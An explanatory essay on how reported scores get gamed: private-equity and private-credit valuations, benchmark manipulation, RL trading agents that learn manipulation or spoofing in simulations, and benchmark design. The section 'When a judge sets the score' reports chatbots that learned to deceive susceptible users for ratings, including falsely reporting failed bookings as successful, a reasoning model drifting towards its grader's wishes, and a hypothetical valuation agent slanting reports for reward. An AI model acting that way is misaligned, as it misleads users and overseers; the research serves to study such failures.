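A private-equity firm buys companies with money that investors have committed for about ten years. Buyout funds take over established companies, and venture funds back young ones. The firm usually starts raising its next fund three to six years into the current one, before it has sold many of the companies, so investors have to judge it partly on its own valuations of the rest. Barber and Yasuda (2015), in *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity*, found that a buyout firm whose current fund ranked in the top quarter for its age raised another fund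 at 5.7 times the rate of a firm in the bottom quarter. For venture firms the ratio was 4.5.

Private-equity valuations are usually too low. *How Fair are the Valuations of Private Equity Funds?* (Jenkinson, Sousa and Stucke) studies 761 fund investments by CalPERS, a Californian public pension fund, using quarterly valuations and cash flows. On average, the valuations understated the cash that funds later paid out by around 35%. But they were inflated while the firm managing the fund was raising its next one, and gradually came back down after the new fund had closed to investors.

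Funds could also report their best performance during fundraising because firms sell their most successful companies first and then ask investors for more money. If the manager has valued those companies cautiously, each sale raises the fund's reported performance without any inflated valuations. Barber and Yasuda tested this explanation on more than 800 American funds raised between 1993 and 2009. As it predicts, performance peaked most clearly in funds that had sold many companies.

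But there was also a peak among funds that had sold few companies, if the firm was small or young or had a weak record. These funds later marked down their holdings more often and by larger amounts. Barber and Yasuda also calculated how an investor would have done by buying into a fund at its NAV and holding until the end. In buyout funds, the investor would have done worse by buying during fundraising than at other times, particularly when a firm with a weak record had sold little. The results for venture funds were not statistically significant.

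Barber and Yasuda quote Bruce Karpati, an SEC enforcement official, who said in 2013 that the agency had seen managers write up assets during fundraising and write them down soon afterwards. His statement supports their interpretation but doesn't show how common the practice was.

Data on individual companies suggest another reason for the later markdowns, which is that some funds overpaid. Huether (2019), in *Do Private Equity Managers Raise Funds on (Sur)real Returns?*, examined 2,451 investments by 121 American buyout funds and found no evidence of inflated valuations. Only companies bought less than a year before fundraising lost value afterwards, and only in funds with poor reputations. These funds had been slow to invest, then hurried to spend their remaining money because unspent money makes it harder to raise more, and they paid about 35% too much.

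Huether found that managers did not invent values, but fundraising still affected the score. If a firm pays $135 million for a company worth $100 million and values it at cost, the mark is $35 million too high. The investors have also lost money, which would not have happened if the firm had only exaggerated the value of a company it already owned.

### Investors partly see through inflated marks

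Inflating a valuation helps a firm raise money only if investors believe the valuation. Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2016), in *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, compared the returns of 2,071 buyout and venture funds with the stock market's, before and after each firm began investing its next fund. If a firm never raised another fund, they split the comparison at a date about three years before the old fund's last report, when the firm was probably making its final attempt to raise one.

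Funds whose firms succeeded in raising another fund continued to beat the stock market on average, though by less than before. Funds whose firms failed reported better returns while the firm was probably seeking money, then fell behind the market as they sold or wrote off their companies. Brown and colleagues also found that firms were less likely to have raised another fund if the current fund's performance later dropped. This effect was about as large as that of ranking in the top third of similar funds, which changed the chance of success by 8 to 12 percentage points.

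Investors try to check the manager's valuations. Brown and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 investors in which 30% made their own estimates of what a fund's unsold companies were worth. Brown and colleagues conclude that investors see through much of the manipulation. However, the drop in performance came after investors had made their decisions, and some of the firms may have been unlucky. A failed fundraising might also hurt the old fund, for example if good staff leave.

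Some inflated valuations may still have helped firms raise another fund. Among the firms that did, slightly more of their current funds later fell from the top third to the bottom third than rose from the bottom third to the top.

A firm with a poor fund may inflate its valuations even if this usually fails, because it will probably close if it cannot raise more money and so has little reputation left to protect. A successful firm has reason to value its companies cautiously, because it can raise money without exaggerating and caution protects it from looking dishonest if a company later does badly. Brown and colleagues (2018) report that cautious valuations and returning cash to investors both improved a firm's chances of raising another fund.

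Much of this evidence predates tighter accounting rules. Since 2009, American private-equity firms have had to estimate fair value every quarter, whereas before they could often keep valuing a company at its purchase price. Sefiloglu (2023) found that fair-value accounting made buyout funds' interim valuations significantly more accurate.

### One loan at 77 cents and 91 cents

Private credit funds lend directly to companies, and their loans rarely trade. In the United States, many of these funds are business development companies (BDCs), which must report each holding's value to the SEC every quarter. Outsiders can therefore compare the values different lenders report for the same loan.

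One of these loans was to Medallia, a company whose software analyses customer feedback. The private-equity firm Thoma Bravo bought Medallia for $6.4 billion in 2021, partly with money from private lenders. In November 2025, Bloomberg's *Apollo, KKR See Record-Wide Gap on Valuing Stressed Private Loan* reported that an Apollo fund valued the loan at 77 cents on the dollar, while a fund managed by KKR and Future Standard valued it at 91 cents. The financial news service 9fin confirms that both valuations were for the third quarter of 2025.

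The table shows how three lenders' marks changed, in cents on the dollar. The figures up to September 2025 come from Octus' *PIK, Nonaccrual, Swap*, a case study by a credit data company. The December figures come from the holdings listed in KBRA's *Private Credit* (2026), a rating agency's report on the loan.

| Fund | December 2024 | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Debt Solutions | 86.8 | 77.3 | about 73 |
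| Blackstone Secured Lending | 94.0 | 82.2 | about 78 |
| FS KKR Capital | 97.7 | 91.2 | about 79 |

The marks then fell to an average of 61.2 cents, according to With Intelligence's *Thoma Bravo hands Medallia to lenders*, and in 2026 the lenders took control of the company. Thoma Bravo lost the roughly $5 billion it had invested.

Apollo's mark was closest to the later values, but the 91-cent mark was not necessarily dishonest, because a manager in September might reasonably have expected a better outcome. Medallia had been paying part of its interest by adding it to the debt. At the end of 2025 the lenders refused to let it continue, and the annual cost of its debt rose to about $300 million, against earnings of $200 million.

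To see how much room this left, suppose the loan could end only in full repayment or in a takeover in which the lenders recovered 60 cents on the dollar. If we ignore the time until either outcome, a mark of 77 cents implies a 42.5% chance of repayment, and a mark of 91 cents implies 77.5%. The fact that the takeover happened does not show which estimate was more reasonable beforehand.

The KKR fund also had little to gain from this one mark. It held about $235 million of the loan, so the 14-cent gap came to roughly $33 million, or 0.25% of a portfolio worth $13 billion. Marking many loans too high would have a much larger effect.

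Bloomberg described such large gaps as rare, and KBRA argued in an earlier *Private Credit* report that isolated cases could not support conclusions about the whole industry. KBRA rates some of these funds' debt, so it has an interest in the question, but its point is reasonable. However, agreement among lenders would not show that their marks were right, because they can all have reasons to delay bad news. According to With Intelligence, Medallia's lenders kept the loan near its full value until late 2024, although it had run into trouble after interest rates rose in 2022.

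Investors who leave a fund receive NAV, so if the manager's marks are too high, those who stay bear the loss. In the first quarter of 2026, investors asked to withdraw an average of 12.1% of their money from the largest BDCs not listed on an exchange, which can restrict withdrawals above 5%. *Understanding Fair Value in Private Credit* (2026), from Houlihan Lokey, a firm that values private loans, cites the SEC's examination priorities for 2026 as a reason for managers to be able to defend their marks.

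### Differences in information

Houlihan Lokey says lenders can honestly mark the same loan at different values because they have different information. One lender may have the borrower's audited accounts while another is still using management's estimates. A lender that sends an observer to the borrower's board meetings may also know that talks about easing the loan's terms are going well.

*Valuation Discipline in Private Credit* (Jang and Kim, 2025) tested this explanation by comparing the marks BDCs reported with the values outside appraisers recommended. The investment writer Larry Swedroe summarises the paper's figures. The data run from 2014 to 2023 and include 98 of 173 BDCs. At least 76% of BDCs used appraisers, and 58% had to do so under agreements with their own lenders. Reported marks rarely exceeded the appraisals by much, except during the COVID-19 pandemic.

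The pandemic results support the information explanation. The lead lender on a loan usually negotiates with a borrower in trouble, so it learns things other lenders do not. Lead lenders received higher appraisals than other lenders, and their reported marks exceeded those appraisals less often. Differences in valuation methods or the timing of accounts did not explain this. Jang and Kim also found no sign that an appraiser favoured its longer-standing clients when two clients held the same loan.

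These results make it unlikely that bias explains all the differences between marks, but they don't rule it out. Managers usually choose and pay the appraisers. Appraisers valued only about a fifth of the loans in an average quarter, and those loans may not have been typical. A lead lender may also share information selectively, such as by telling the appraiser about a promising negotiation but not a bad sales forecast.

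A close match between marks and appraisals is reassuring only if the appraiser worked independently. Houlihan Lokey explains that some appraisers only check whether the manager's proposed mark is reasonable. If the appraiser would accept anything from 80 to 92 cents, a manager who proposes 92 will match the appraisal perfectly. Other appraisers set their own range without starting from the manager's figure, although the manager may still be able to choose the top of it.

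To separate information from bias, researchers would need to know what the loans eventually paid. For each mark they could calculate

error = value of later payments − mark,

discounting the payments back to the date of the mark. A manager with poor information will make large errors, but they should not depend on what the manager stands to gain. A biased manager's errors will be lower, meaning that the marks were too high, when a high mark brings a fee, helps with fundraising or keeps the fund within its borrowing limits.

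Comparing the same manager's marks at different times, or different managers' marks on the same loan, reveals more about inflated valuations than the average error does. Private-equity marks were too low for most of a fund's life, so a manager who inflated them during fundraising might have an average error close to zero. When lenders value the same loan, the lead lender may have both better information and more to gain, so its higher marks could have either cause. If they reflect better information, they should also predict the eventual payments better than other lenders' marks do.

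Changes in valuation rules could provide another test for bias. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a newer research project, has collected credit agreements for 281 BDCs and extracted their terms on loan valuation. If a fund's marks fell when its lenders gained the right to demand an independent appraisal, while other funds' marks on the same loans did not change, bias would be the more likely explanation.

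### Buying below NAV and recording a gain

Managers can also profit from marks that somebody else has set. An evergreen fund has no fixed end date, and investors can join or, within limits, leave at NAV. New money arrives continuously and the manager has to invest it quickly, often by buying secondaries, which are existing investors' stakes in older private funds. At a conference covered by the Luxembourg business magazine Delano, the analyst Evan Clark said that 40% to 50% of the assets in these funds were going into secondaries.

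Investors in a private-equity fund usually can't withdraw their money early, so those who need cash have to find a buyer for their stake. Bollen and Sensoy (2015), in *How Much For A Haircut*, note that these stakes usually sell at a substantial discount to net asset value (NAV), and that discounts can reach fire-sale levels in a crisis.

Suppose an evergreen fund with a NAV of $400 million pays $80 million for a stake in an older fund, which values the stake at $100 million. American accounting rules generally let the buyer use the older fund's reported NAV, so the evergreen fund can record the stake at $100 million at its next valuation. Its NAV then rises to $420 million, a return of 5%, although none of the underlying companies has improved. If the manager takes 12.5% of gains, it earns a fee of $2.5 million from the purchase.

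The gain may be real if the seller accepted $80 million only because it needed cash. In that case the evergreen fund got a bargain and can collect the full value by waiting, though Clark points out that the return builds up over time, not on the day of purchase. But the discount may exist because buyers doubt the older fund's valuations. If the stake is worth only $80 million, the gain will eventually reverse, and anyone who joins the fund at the new NAV pays 5% too much.

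The fund reports the same gain in both cases, which can lead its manager to choose worse investments. Suppose one stake costs 95 cents per dollar of reported NAV and is worth the full dollar. Another costs 70 cents but is worth only 65, because the older fund has exaggerated its marks. The manager has $80 million to spend:

| Stake | Reported gain | Real gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 95 cents, worth 100 | $4.2 million | $4.2 million gain |
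| Costs 70 cents, worth 65 | $34.3 million | $5.7 million loss |

A manager paid on the next NAV would choose the second stake, whereas one paid on realised cash would choose the first. Neither manager falsifies a mark, so this is gaming a poor proxy, not tampering with its inputs.

The boost shrinks as the fund grows. Once its NAV reaches $840 million, another $20 million gain adds only 2.4%, so the manager has to buy more discounted stakes to report the same return. PitchBook's *Evergreen Funds* (2026) advises investors to be cautious about using such early returns to predict later ones. An AI agent that managed a similar fund and received the change in NAV as its reward could learn to seek out stakes with the most exaggerated marks, even if it never set a mark or moved a price itself.

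## What trained AI systems do with a score they can move

Fund managers know that a late purchase can lift the closing price, but a trained agent has to learn this by trial and error. It may never learn it if the gain is small or prices are erratic. Most tests of what agents learn have used simulated markets, where researchers know what the asset is worth and can run the same trading day thousands of times.

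### Trading at a loss to move a benchmark

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) simulates a market in which one trader profits from moving a benchmark. The market has a limit order book for a single asset, whose underlying value varies around 100,000. The manipulator and ten other traders arrive at random, each about 50 times in a run of 10,000 time steps. On each visit a trader cancels its old orders and offers to buy or sell one unit. No trader can own or owe more than ten units.

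The ten other traders have no stake in the benchmark. Each works out what a unit is worth to it from a noisy estimate of the asset's value and its own preference for holding more or less. It then offers a price that would give it a random profit of up to 1,000, or accepts a standing offer that gives it a large enough fraction of that profit. The manipulator follows the same rule but shifts its prices by a fixed amount. To raise the benchmark, it bids more when it buys and asks more when it sells.

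The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price over the whole run. Every trade is for one unit, so this is just the average of all the trade prices. The manipulator tries to maximise

trading profit + h × benchmark,

where h is its outside holding, an amount of some contract that pays according to the benchmark. The researchers set h to 40 or −40. With a holding of 40, the manipulator gains 40 for each point the benchmark rises, four times as much as it could gain from owning the asset.

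Suppose the manipulator holds 40 units, values each at 100,000 and buys one for 101,500. To recover the 1,500 it loses on the trade, it needs the benchmark to rise by 37.5 points, less than 0.04%. One price that is 1,500 too high raises an average of n trades by 1,500/n, so the purchase pays for itself if the run contains fewer than 40 trades. A run produces about 550 orders, so it may well contain more than 40 trades. In that case the manipulator also has to raise the prices at which others trade, which it can do by buying up the cheapest offers and holding back its own sales.

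Shearer and colleagues let the manipulator choose a shift of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000, while the other traders chose how readily to accept standing offers. They ran at least 50,000 simulations for each combination of strategies they examined, and looked for combinations in which no trader would gain by switching. They did this for both holdings and three kinds of market, which differed in how much the asset's value moved and how accurately traders could observe it. In every setting, the manipulator shifted its prices by 2,500 in at least one of these combinations. Manipulation reduced its trading profit, but it gained more from the holding than it lost in trading.

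The other traders also gained, because the manipulator overpaid them, so the people best placed to notice the manipulation had no reason to stop it. If the seller in the example thought the unit was worth 101,000, selling it at 101,500 earned the seller 500. But the manipulator lost 1,500 on that trade, so the two together were 1,000 worse off, because the unit had passed to someone who valued it less. Whoever held the other side of the benchmark contract paid for both the manipulator's profit and the other traders' gains.

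The researchers wrote the manipulator's strategy in these simulations and used the results to find which of five shifts were profitable. The manipulator itself did not learn. Shearer and Rauterberg later added manipulators whose strategies came from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the orders. They report that these manipulators also lost money in the market but gained more through the benchmark.

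The outside holding makes training reinforce losing trades. If h is zero, a purchase at 101,500 costs the agent 1,500, and training makes it less likely. If h is 40, the same purchase can increase the reward, so training makes it more likely. Someone who looked only at the agent's own trades would conclude that it trades badly. A designer could create this incentive by accident, for example by rewarding an agent with the total profit of a trading desk that also owns contracts tied to the benchmark.

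### Finding a profitable round trip

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent that had no outside holding, so it could profit only from the weakness in its simulated market. They created that weakness by making an order's permanent impact on the price depend very little on the order's size. An order for ten units moved the price only 1.26 times as far as an order for one. The agent traded for 21 steps, could buy or sell up to 15 units at each step, and had to finish with no holdings. It observed only its holdings, the time and the price.

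The agent consists of two neural networks, a critic and an actor. The critic learns to predict the total reward that will follow an order, and the actor learns to choose orders for which the critic predicts a high reward. Early in training, the agent added large random amounts to its orders, so it tried both buying and selling. After 500 practice episodes, it had settled on buying a little in each of the first 20 steps and selling everything in the last.

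The market's equations show how good this plan can be. Buying a units in each of the first 20 steps and selling them all in the last earns, on average,

0.021 × a^1.1 − 0.126 × a².

The first term is the gain from pushing up the price, and the second is the cost of temporary impact. The best choice is to buy about 0.07 units at a time, which earns about 0.0005. The agent also averaged 0.0005 in 1,000 test runs at moderate volatility, so it came close to the best version of this simple plan. But the profit was far from reliable, because the result of a single run typically varied by about 15 times that amount.

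Tsaknaki and colleagues compared the agent with a method that knew the form of the equations but had to estimate their parameters from sample orders. They also tested an optimiser that knew the parameters exactly. The table shows average profits in ten-thousandths.

| Method | Low volatility | Moderate volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL agent, 500 episodes | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Estimated equations, 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
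| Estimated equations, 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| True equations | 23 | 25 | 48 |

At moderate volatility, the agent did better than a rival with ten times as much data, because the rival's estimates were poor. From 500 sample orders, the rival estimated the exponent relating impact to order size at 0.79 on average, when the true value was 0.1, and it lost a lot of money by planning trades with the wrong equations. With 5,000 orders, it roughly broke even, and its profit differed significantly from zero in only 5 of 100 repetitions, about as often as would happen by chance. At low volatility, 5,000 orders gave the rival good enough estimates to beat the agent.

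At moderate volatility, the optimiser with the true equations earned five times as much as the agent on average. But its results varied so much that only the agent's average profit was significantly different from zero. At high volatility, neither made a statistically significant profit.

The high setting is also the realistic one, because the researchers derived it from the volatility of Microsoft's shares in April 2018. The two lower settings are less than a fifth as volatile. An agent that practised for only 500 episodes would therefore probably miss any such weakness in a stock like Microsoft.

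The published reward formula also helped the agent. It adds the value of each purchase to the reward instead of subtracting it, which encourages the agent to buy, and the last step then forces it to sell. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent learned to sell first and buy back at the end, so the formula determined the direction of its trades. But the agent still had to learn to trade in small amounts. Buying the maximum of 15 units at each step would have lost about 28 per run, tens of thousands of times more than the agent earned.

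Earlier experiments differed in how much of the manipulation the researchers specified. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues that defined honest and manipulative actions in advance, so the agent only had to learn when the manipulative ones were profitable, given trading costs, penalties and liquidity. In a 2020 experiment by Takanobu Mizuta, a genetic algorithm, which improves strategies by repeated variation and selection, found a pump-and-dump scheme without being given one. The market included trend-following traders, so a trader could buy to start a price rise, wait for them to push the price higher, and then sell to them.

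### Posting to sway other traders

A trader can also move a price by persuading others to trade. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave an RL agent a way to do this. The agent traded eight well-known stocks and an S&P 500 index fund, one at a time, on a simulated exchange that replayed five days of real Nasdaq orders. Its reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value.

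About every 30 seconds, the agent chose two numbers. The first was the number of shares to buy or sell. The second, between −1 and 1, set the tone of a social media post about the stock, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small language model then wrote the post. Byrd did not tell the agent what the second number did or how to use it.

Another trader read a sample of recent posts about once a minute. It used a second language model to classify each as positive, neutral or negative, then traded on the assumption that the price would follow the prevailing mood. Most of the posts came from simulated analysts and traders, but the agent posted to the same feed.

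The agent made an average of $533 in an hour of trading when it could not post and $803 when it could, an increase of 50%. Its profit rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to choose the mood of its posts so that the other trader would trade in a direction that helped the agent.

But the other trader's average loss grew only from about $17 to $20, so most of the agent's extra $270 must have come from the replayed orders or from a higher value for shares the agent still held. Replayed orders arrive in the same sequence whatever happens to the price, whereas real traders would change theirs, so an agent can exploit replayed orders in ways that might not work in a live market.

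The results also varied a lot. If we treat the 180 trials with posts and the 180 without as independent, a difference of $270 or more in either direction would occur by chance about one time in six. Matching the trials by stock and day would give a more sensitive test. Byrd also measured the effect of posting only on the hour of data the agent had trained on. When the agent traded without the other trader, it averaged more than $500 on its training hour but only about $20 on a later half-hour. The 50% increase is therefore a poor guide to what such posts would earn in a real market.

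The other trader was also an easy target, because it never learned to discount the posts. Byrd suggests replacing it with a second RL agent, which could learn to ignore the feed once manipulation made it misleading. Real victims might fall between these two, since some trading systems use language models to classify news as good or bad for a stock.

In an earlier experiment, Byrd found that an RL agent could learn spoofing without anyone intending it to. Spoofing means placing orders one plans to cancel, to make supply or demand look larger than it is. It worked because other traders in the simulation watched the order book. In both experiments the agent profited by changing what others believed, so a designer who checks only how far an agent's completed trades move the price would miss part of its influence.

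### When a judge sets the score

A language model trained on ratings is like a manager whose holdings are valued by an outside appraiser. The ratings may come from a user or from another model, called a grader.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes chatbots trained on ratings from simulated users. The chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. A booking assistant, for example, told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

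Such selective behaviour is hard to find by sampling. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. A fund manager who overstated the value of only a few obscure loans would be similarly hard to catch. The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat judges differently according to how easily it can influence them. It does not show how often real users would fall for the same tactics, because the models are now old and other language models played the users.

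Højmark and colleagues tested whether training makes a model care more about its grader's wishes than other people's (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a single RL run without safety training, and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

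In this run, more training moved the model towards whatever it believed would earn reward. This is relevant to Turner's argument that RL does not usually produce agents whose main goal is reward. But a single run without safety training is not enough to establish how strong the tendency is in released models.

A language model that managed private loans could face a similar choice. Suppose it writes valuation reports and earns more reward when a grader accepts a high valuation. If it has learned that the grader gives a lot of weight to new customers, it can describe the borrower's latest contracts at length and mention falling sales only briefly. Every figure would be correct, but the valuation would be too high. A trading agent has to discover by experiment what moves a price, whereas a language model may be able to infer from the task description what its grader rewards.

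### From simulated markets to real ones

The trading firm Hudson River Trading describes a project in which an RL agent trained in a simulator built from historical market data learned when to trade. The main difficulty was that financial rewards are very noisy. Noise also kept Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent from earning a significant profit at the realistic level of volatility.

A simulator that replays orders from traders who cannot respond, as Byrd's does, can make manipulation look easier than it is. A simulator that leaves out price impact, like the sample environment in *AlphaZeroBeta*, can hide an opportunity for manipulation.

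Most of these experiments also contain only one learning agent. In *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025), several deep RL agents learn at once, and each disturbs the returns the others learn from. This reduces their profits and makes the market less efficient and less liquid. The study therefore urges caution about results that hold the rest of the market fixed. Manipulation might be harder to learn in a market with many learners than in a simulation with one. But several agents can also collude. In simulations by Dou et al. (2025), AI traders sustained collusive profits without agreeing or intending to collude.

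None of the market experiments shows a deployed agent that learned to manipulate a real price. Athena's trading shows that an algorithm can move a real closing price in a few seconds, but people wrote that algorithm to do so. The simulations show that training can find manipulative strategies that nobody programmed, but only in markets where the researchers knew manipulation would be profitable or had made it so.

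An agent's failure to find a strategy in a simulation is weak evidence that it would be safe in a real market. Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent used small networks and trained for only 500 episodes, and a firm could train a much larger one for far longer. A trading agent built on a language model might start out with the strategy, because its training text probably includes descriptions of marking the close. Noisy prices would then offer less protection, since the agent would not have to discover the strategy through thousands of random trades.

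## Choosing which price to use and when to take it

The manager in the original fund example can add $202,000 to a quarter's score because the score depends on one price at one known moment. A designer can make that gain more expensive by using a different price, such as the day's average. The designer can also value the fund or pay the manager later, after the price has had time to fall back.

### Averaging over the day

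American exchanges are open for six and a half hours a day, or 13 half-hours. Suppose the fund values its shares at the average of 13 half-hourly prices, and the impact of each purchase fades before the next half-hour. To raise the average by 20 cents, the manager has to raise all 13 prices by 20 cents, buying 20,000 shares each time. These purchases total about $5.2 million, and the real loss rises from $2,000 to $26,000. The original million shares still show a gain of $200,000.

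The manager has only $1 million in cash, which is too little for a 20-cent rise. But spending the cash evenly over the day would raise the average by almost 4 cents, adding about $38,000 to the value of the original shares at a loss of less than $1,000. Spending the same cash just before the close would raise a single closing price by 49 cents. Averaging limits how far the manager can move the score, but small rises still cost very little.

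The protection also depends on how quickly the price falls back. If the impact lasted all day, buying 20,000 shares in the first half-hour would raise all 13 prices at the original cost of $2,000. The averaging period therefore has to be much longer than the time the price takes to recover.

A designer could instead pick one of the 13 prices at random after the market closes. A manager who raises one price by 20 cents then has a 1 in 13 chance of a $200,000 gain, worth about $15,400 on average. Under averaging, raising one price adds the same $15,400 for certain, so an agent that maximises its expected score has the same incentive under either rule. Random choice may deter a manager who dislikes risk. But a manager who needs the full 20 cents to earn a bonus might prefer it, because raising just one price could be enough.

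Some benchmarks use the median, the middle price, instead of the mean. Hong Kong's closing price, for example, has been the median of five prices from the last minute of trading, according to *An Explicit Optimal Strategy for Flow Trades at NASDAQ around its Close*. In the fund example, the manager could lift the median 20 cents by raising only 7 of the 13 prices, at a loss of $14,000 instead of $26,000.

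The mean works better here because large price movements are disproportionately expensive. Raising a single price by $2.60 would also lift the mean by 20 cents, but at a loss of $338,000. If moving a price cost the same however far it moved, the cheapest way to lift the mean would be to push one price to an extreme, and the median would be safer. *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) proves that the mean is the hardest to manipulate when there is no fixed cost per price, and the median is the hardest when there is only a fixed cost. When both the fixed cost and the cost of moving a price further matter, the best choice can be a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest prices.

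Fixed costs matter most in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain carry out loans and trades. A trader pays a fee for each transaction, whatever its size, and can sometimes borrow large sums briefly to move a price. These programs also rely on benchmarks to value collateral. Hernando-Veciana describes a trader who spent $10 million inflating the price of a token on the platform Mango Markets, borrowed and withdrew more than $116 million against it, and defaulted.

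Averaging makes a valuation less up to date. If good news lifts the stock from $20 to $22 just after 2 p.m., four of the 13 prices reflect it and the average is $20.62. Anyone who joins the fund that evening gets shares worth $22 for $20.62, at the expense of the existing investors. An average is therefore better for calculating a manager's pay than for setting the price at which investors join and leave. A fund could use a different price for each purpose.

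### How much each trade should count

A simple average of half-hourly prices gives every half-hour the same weight, however little was traded in it. A volume-weighted average price (VWAP) gives more weight to half-hours with more trading. *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) provides a theoretical basis for the common practice of weighting by volume.

The World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014) explains an earlier version of this model. A benchmark administrator sees the price and size of every trade, but not who made it or why. Each price is a noisy estimate of what the asset is worth. The administrator chooses how much weight to give trades of each size to minimise the benchmark's mean squared error, knowing that some traders will accept a loss to move the benchmark.

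A benchmark price should give almost no weight to very small trades, because they are a cheap way to distort it. Oil traders reportedly offered small amounts at a loss to lower a published price, then bought shiploads at the lower price. The weight should rise with the size of the trade but level off for large trades, so that someone with a huge stake in the benchmark cannot dominate it. Using the last traded price breaks both rules, because it gives all the weight to one trade, whatever its size.

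The best benchmark in this model still allows some manipulation. Weights that removed every incentive to manipulate would make poor use of the honest trades, and the benchmark would be less accurate overall.

Letting the weight level off as trades get larger also gives traders a reason to split their orders. If a trade of 10,000 shares gets only three times the weight of a trade of 1,000, a manipulator can more than triple its weight by splitting it into ten trades of 1,000. Splitting an order doesn't change its total weight under VWAP, which weights each trade in proportion to its size. The working-paper version of *Robust Benchmark Design* shows that VWAP is the best linear unbiased benchmark when the administrator cannot detect or deter splitting.

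A benchmark that is hard to move may also be hard for honest traders to match. Mitra's 2019 thesis, *Optimal Benchmarks from a Trader's Perspective*, studies this trade-off. In its model, one trader wants to buy shares at a price as close to the benchmark as possible, and a manipulator wants to push the benchmark up. A purchase moves the price in proportion to its size divided by the volume others trade in the same period.

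Suppose other people trade 900,000 shares in a busy period and 100,000 in a quiet one. If the benchmark weights the two periods equally, the manipulator will buy in the quiet period, where each share moves the benchmark nine times as far. If the weights are 90% and 10%, as in a VWAP, each share has the same effect in either period, and that effect is a fifth of the quiet-period effect under equal weights.

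The honest trader would prefer fixed weights. If each period has a weight of one half, the trader can match the benchmark price exactly by buying half the shares in each. To match VWAP, the trader has to guess the volumes. Suppose the price is $20 in the first period and $21 in the second, and the trader buys 90% of the order in the first period, paying an average of $20.10. If 70% of the total volume turns out to trade in the first period, the VWAP is $20.30. The trader did better than the benchmark this time, but would have done worse if the price had fallen. A fund faces this risk when it has to buy or sell shares for investors who join or leave at a benchmark price.

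Mitra's compromise combines VWAP with weights fixed in advance according to the volume usually traded at each time of day. The more the designer worries about manipulation, the closer the best mixture is to VWAP. But the choice may make little practical difference, since VWAP, the fixed weights and the mixture had nearly identical distributions in simulations of a market with a closing auction.

Jarrow and Li (2022) reach the opposite conclusion about VWAP. In their model, a large trader deals in both an asset and derivatives based on it. They find that VWAP encourages manipulation, partly because it gives the large trader more influence over the price, and that weighting prices equally discourages manipulation. The results may differ partly because Mitra's weights depend only on other people's trades, while an ordinary VWAP also includes the manipulator's. Heavy buying at an inflated price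 then also increases that price's weight. VWAP is therefore safer when the agent makes up a small part of the market.

### Closing auctions

A closing auction brings together many orders that traders would otherwise place at different times. Suppose this makes the market five times as deep, so each share bought moves the price a fifth as far. The manager in the fund example would then need to buy 100,000 shares to raise the close by 20 cents. The fund would pay the final price for all of them, overpaying by $20,000. It would still report a $200,000 gain on its original shares, but that is $10 of reported gain for each dollar lost, instead of about $100.

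The broadest evidence comes from *How should we ring the closing bell?* (Dyhrberg, Félez-Viñas and colleagues, 2022), which studied 45 exchanges that had changed how they set closing prices. It compared 11,586 stocks over the 500 trading days before and after each change, and its controls were exchanges that had not changed at the same time. The typical price reversal after the close was 0.70%. Introducing a call auction, which collects orders after ordinary trading ends, reduced that reversal by 0.06 percentage points and lowered an index of the probability of manipulation by about a fifth of its average value.

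The index comes from Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, who based it on how returns, reversals, spreads and trading volumes behaved in prosecuted cases, so a lower value means prices look less like those in known manipulation cases. Auctions could lower the index by absorbing large honest orders more smoothly, even if people tried to manipulate prices just as often.

The details of the auction also mattered:

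- **Limits on price movements.** Some exchanges restrict how far the auction price can move, or extend the auction if it moves too far. These limits reduced the manipulation index by about as much again as the auction itself.
- **A random closing time.** A manipulator can no longer wait until the last millisecond. This helped in developed markets but appeared to make manipulation somewhat worse in emerging ones.
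- **Published information about orders and the likely price.** This might be expected to help honest traders respond to a manipulator, but it was associated with larger reversals and a higher manipulation index. Dyhrberg and colleagues suggest that traders stay away because they don't want to reveal their plans.

They found no similar benefit in the United States and Canada, where exchanges collect closing orders while ordinary trading continues. Only three exchanges in the sample used this system, so the evidence that it works less well is weak.

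Traders can also adapt to an auction. On 28 November 2005, the Athens exchange replaced a VWAP with a closing auction. Alexakis, Pappas and Skarmeas (2021), in *Market abuse under different close price determination mechanisms*, used records identifying the investor behind each trade and found that large investors' influence on the closing price decreased significantly but did not disappear. Some of it moved to the reference price just before the auction, and manipulation through selling increased.

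Exchanges often use the reference price to limit how high or low the auction price can go. If the auction price must stay within 2% of a reference price of $20, it cannot exceed $20.40. Pushing the reference price up to $20.20 raises the limit to about $20.60. Athena exploited a similar limit at Nasdaq. An auction is safer if its limits depend on an average price over a longer period, which a brief burst of trading can't move far.

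### How long a moved price stays moved

In the fund example, the price falls back overnight, so valuing the fund the next morning would reveal the $2,000 loss. Real prices can take much longer to fall back.

A prediction market lets people bet on an event by trading shares that pay out if it happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment in 817 markets on the website Manifold. They randomly chose whether to push each market's price up by five percentage points, push it down by five, or leave it alone. This randomization let them estimate how prices would have moved without their bets.

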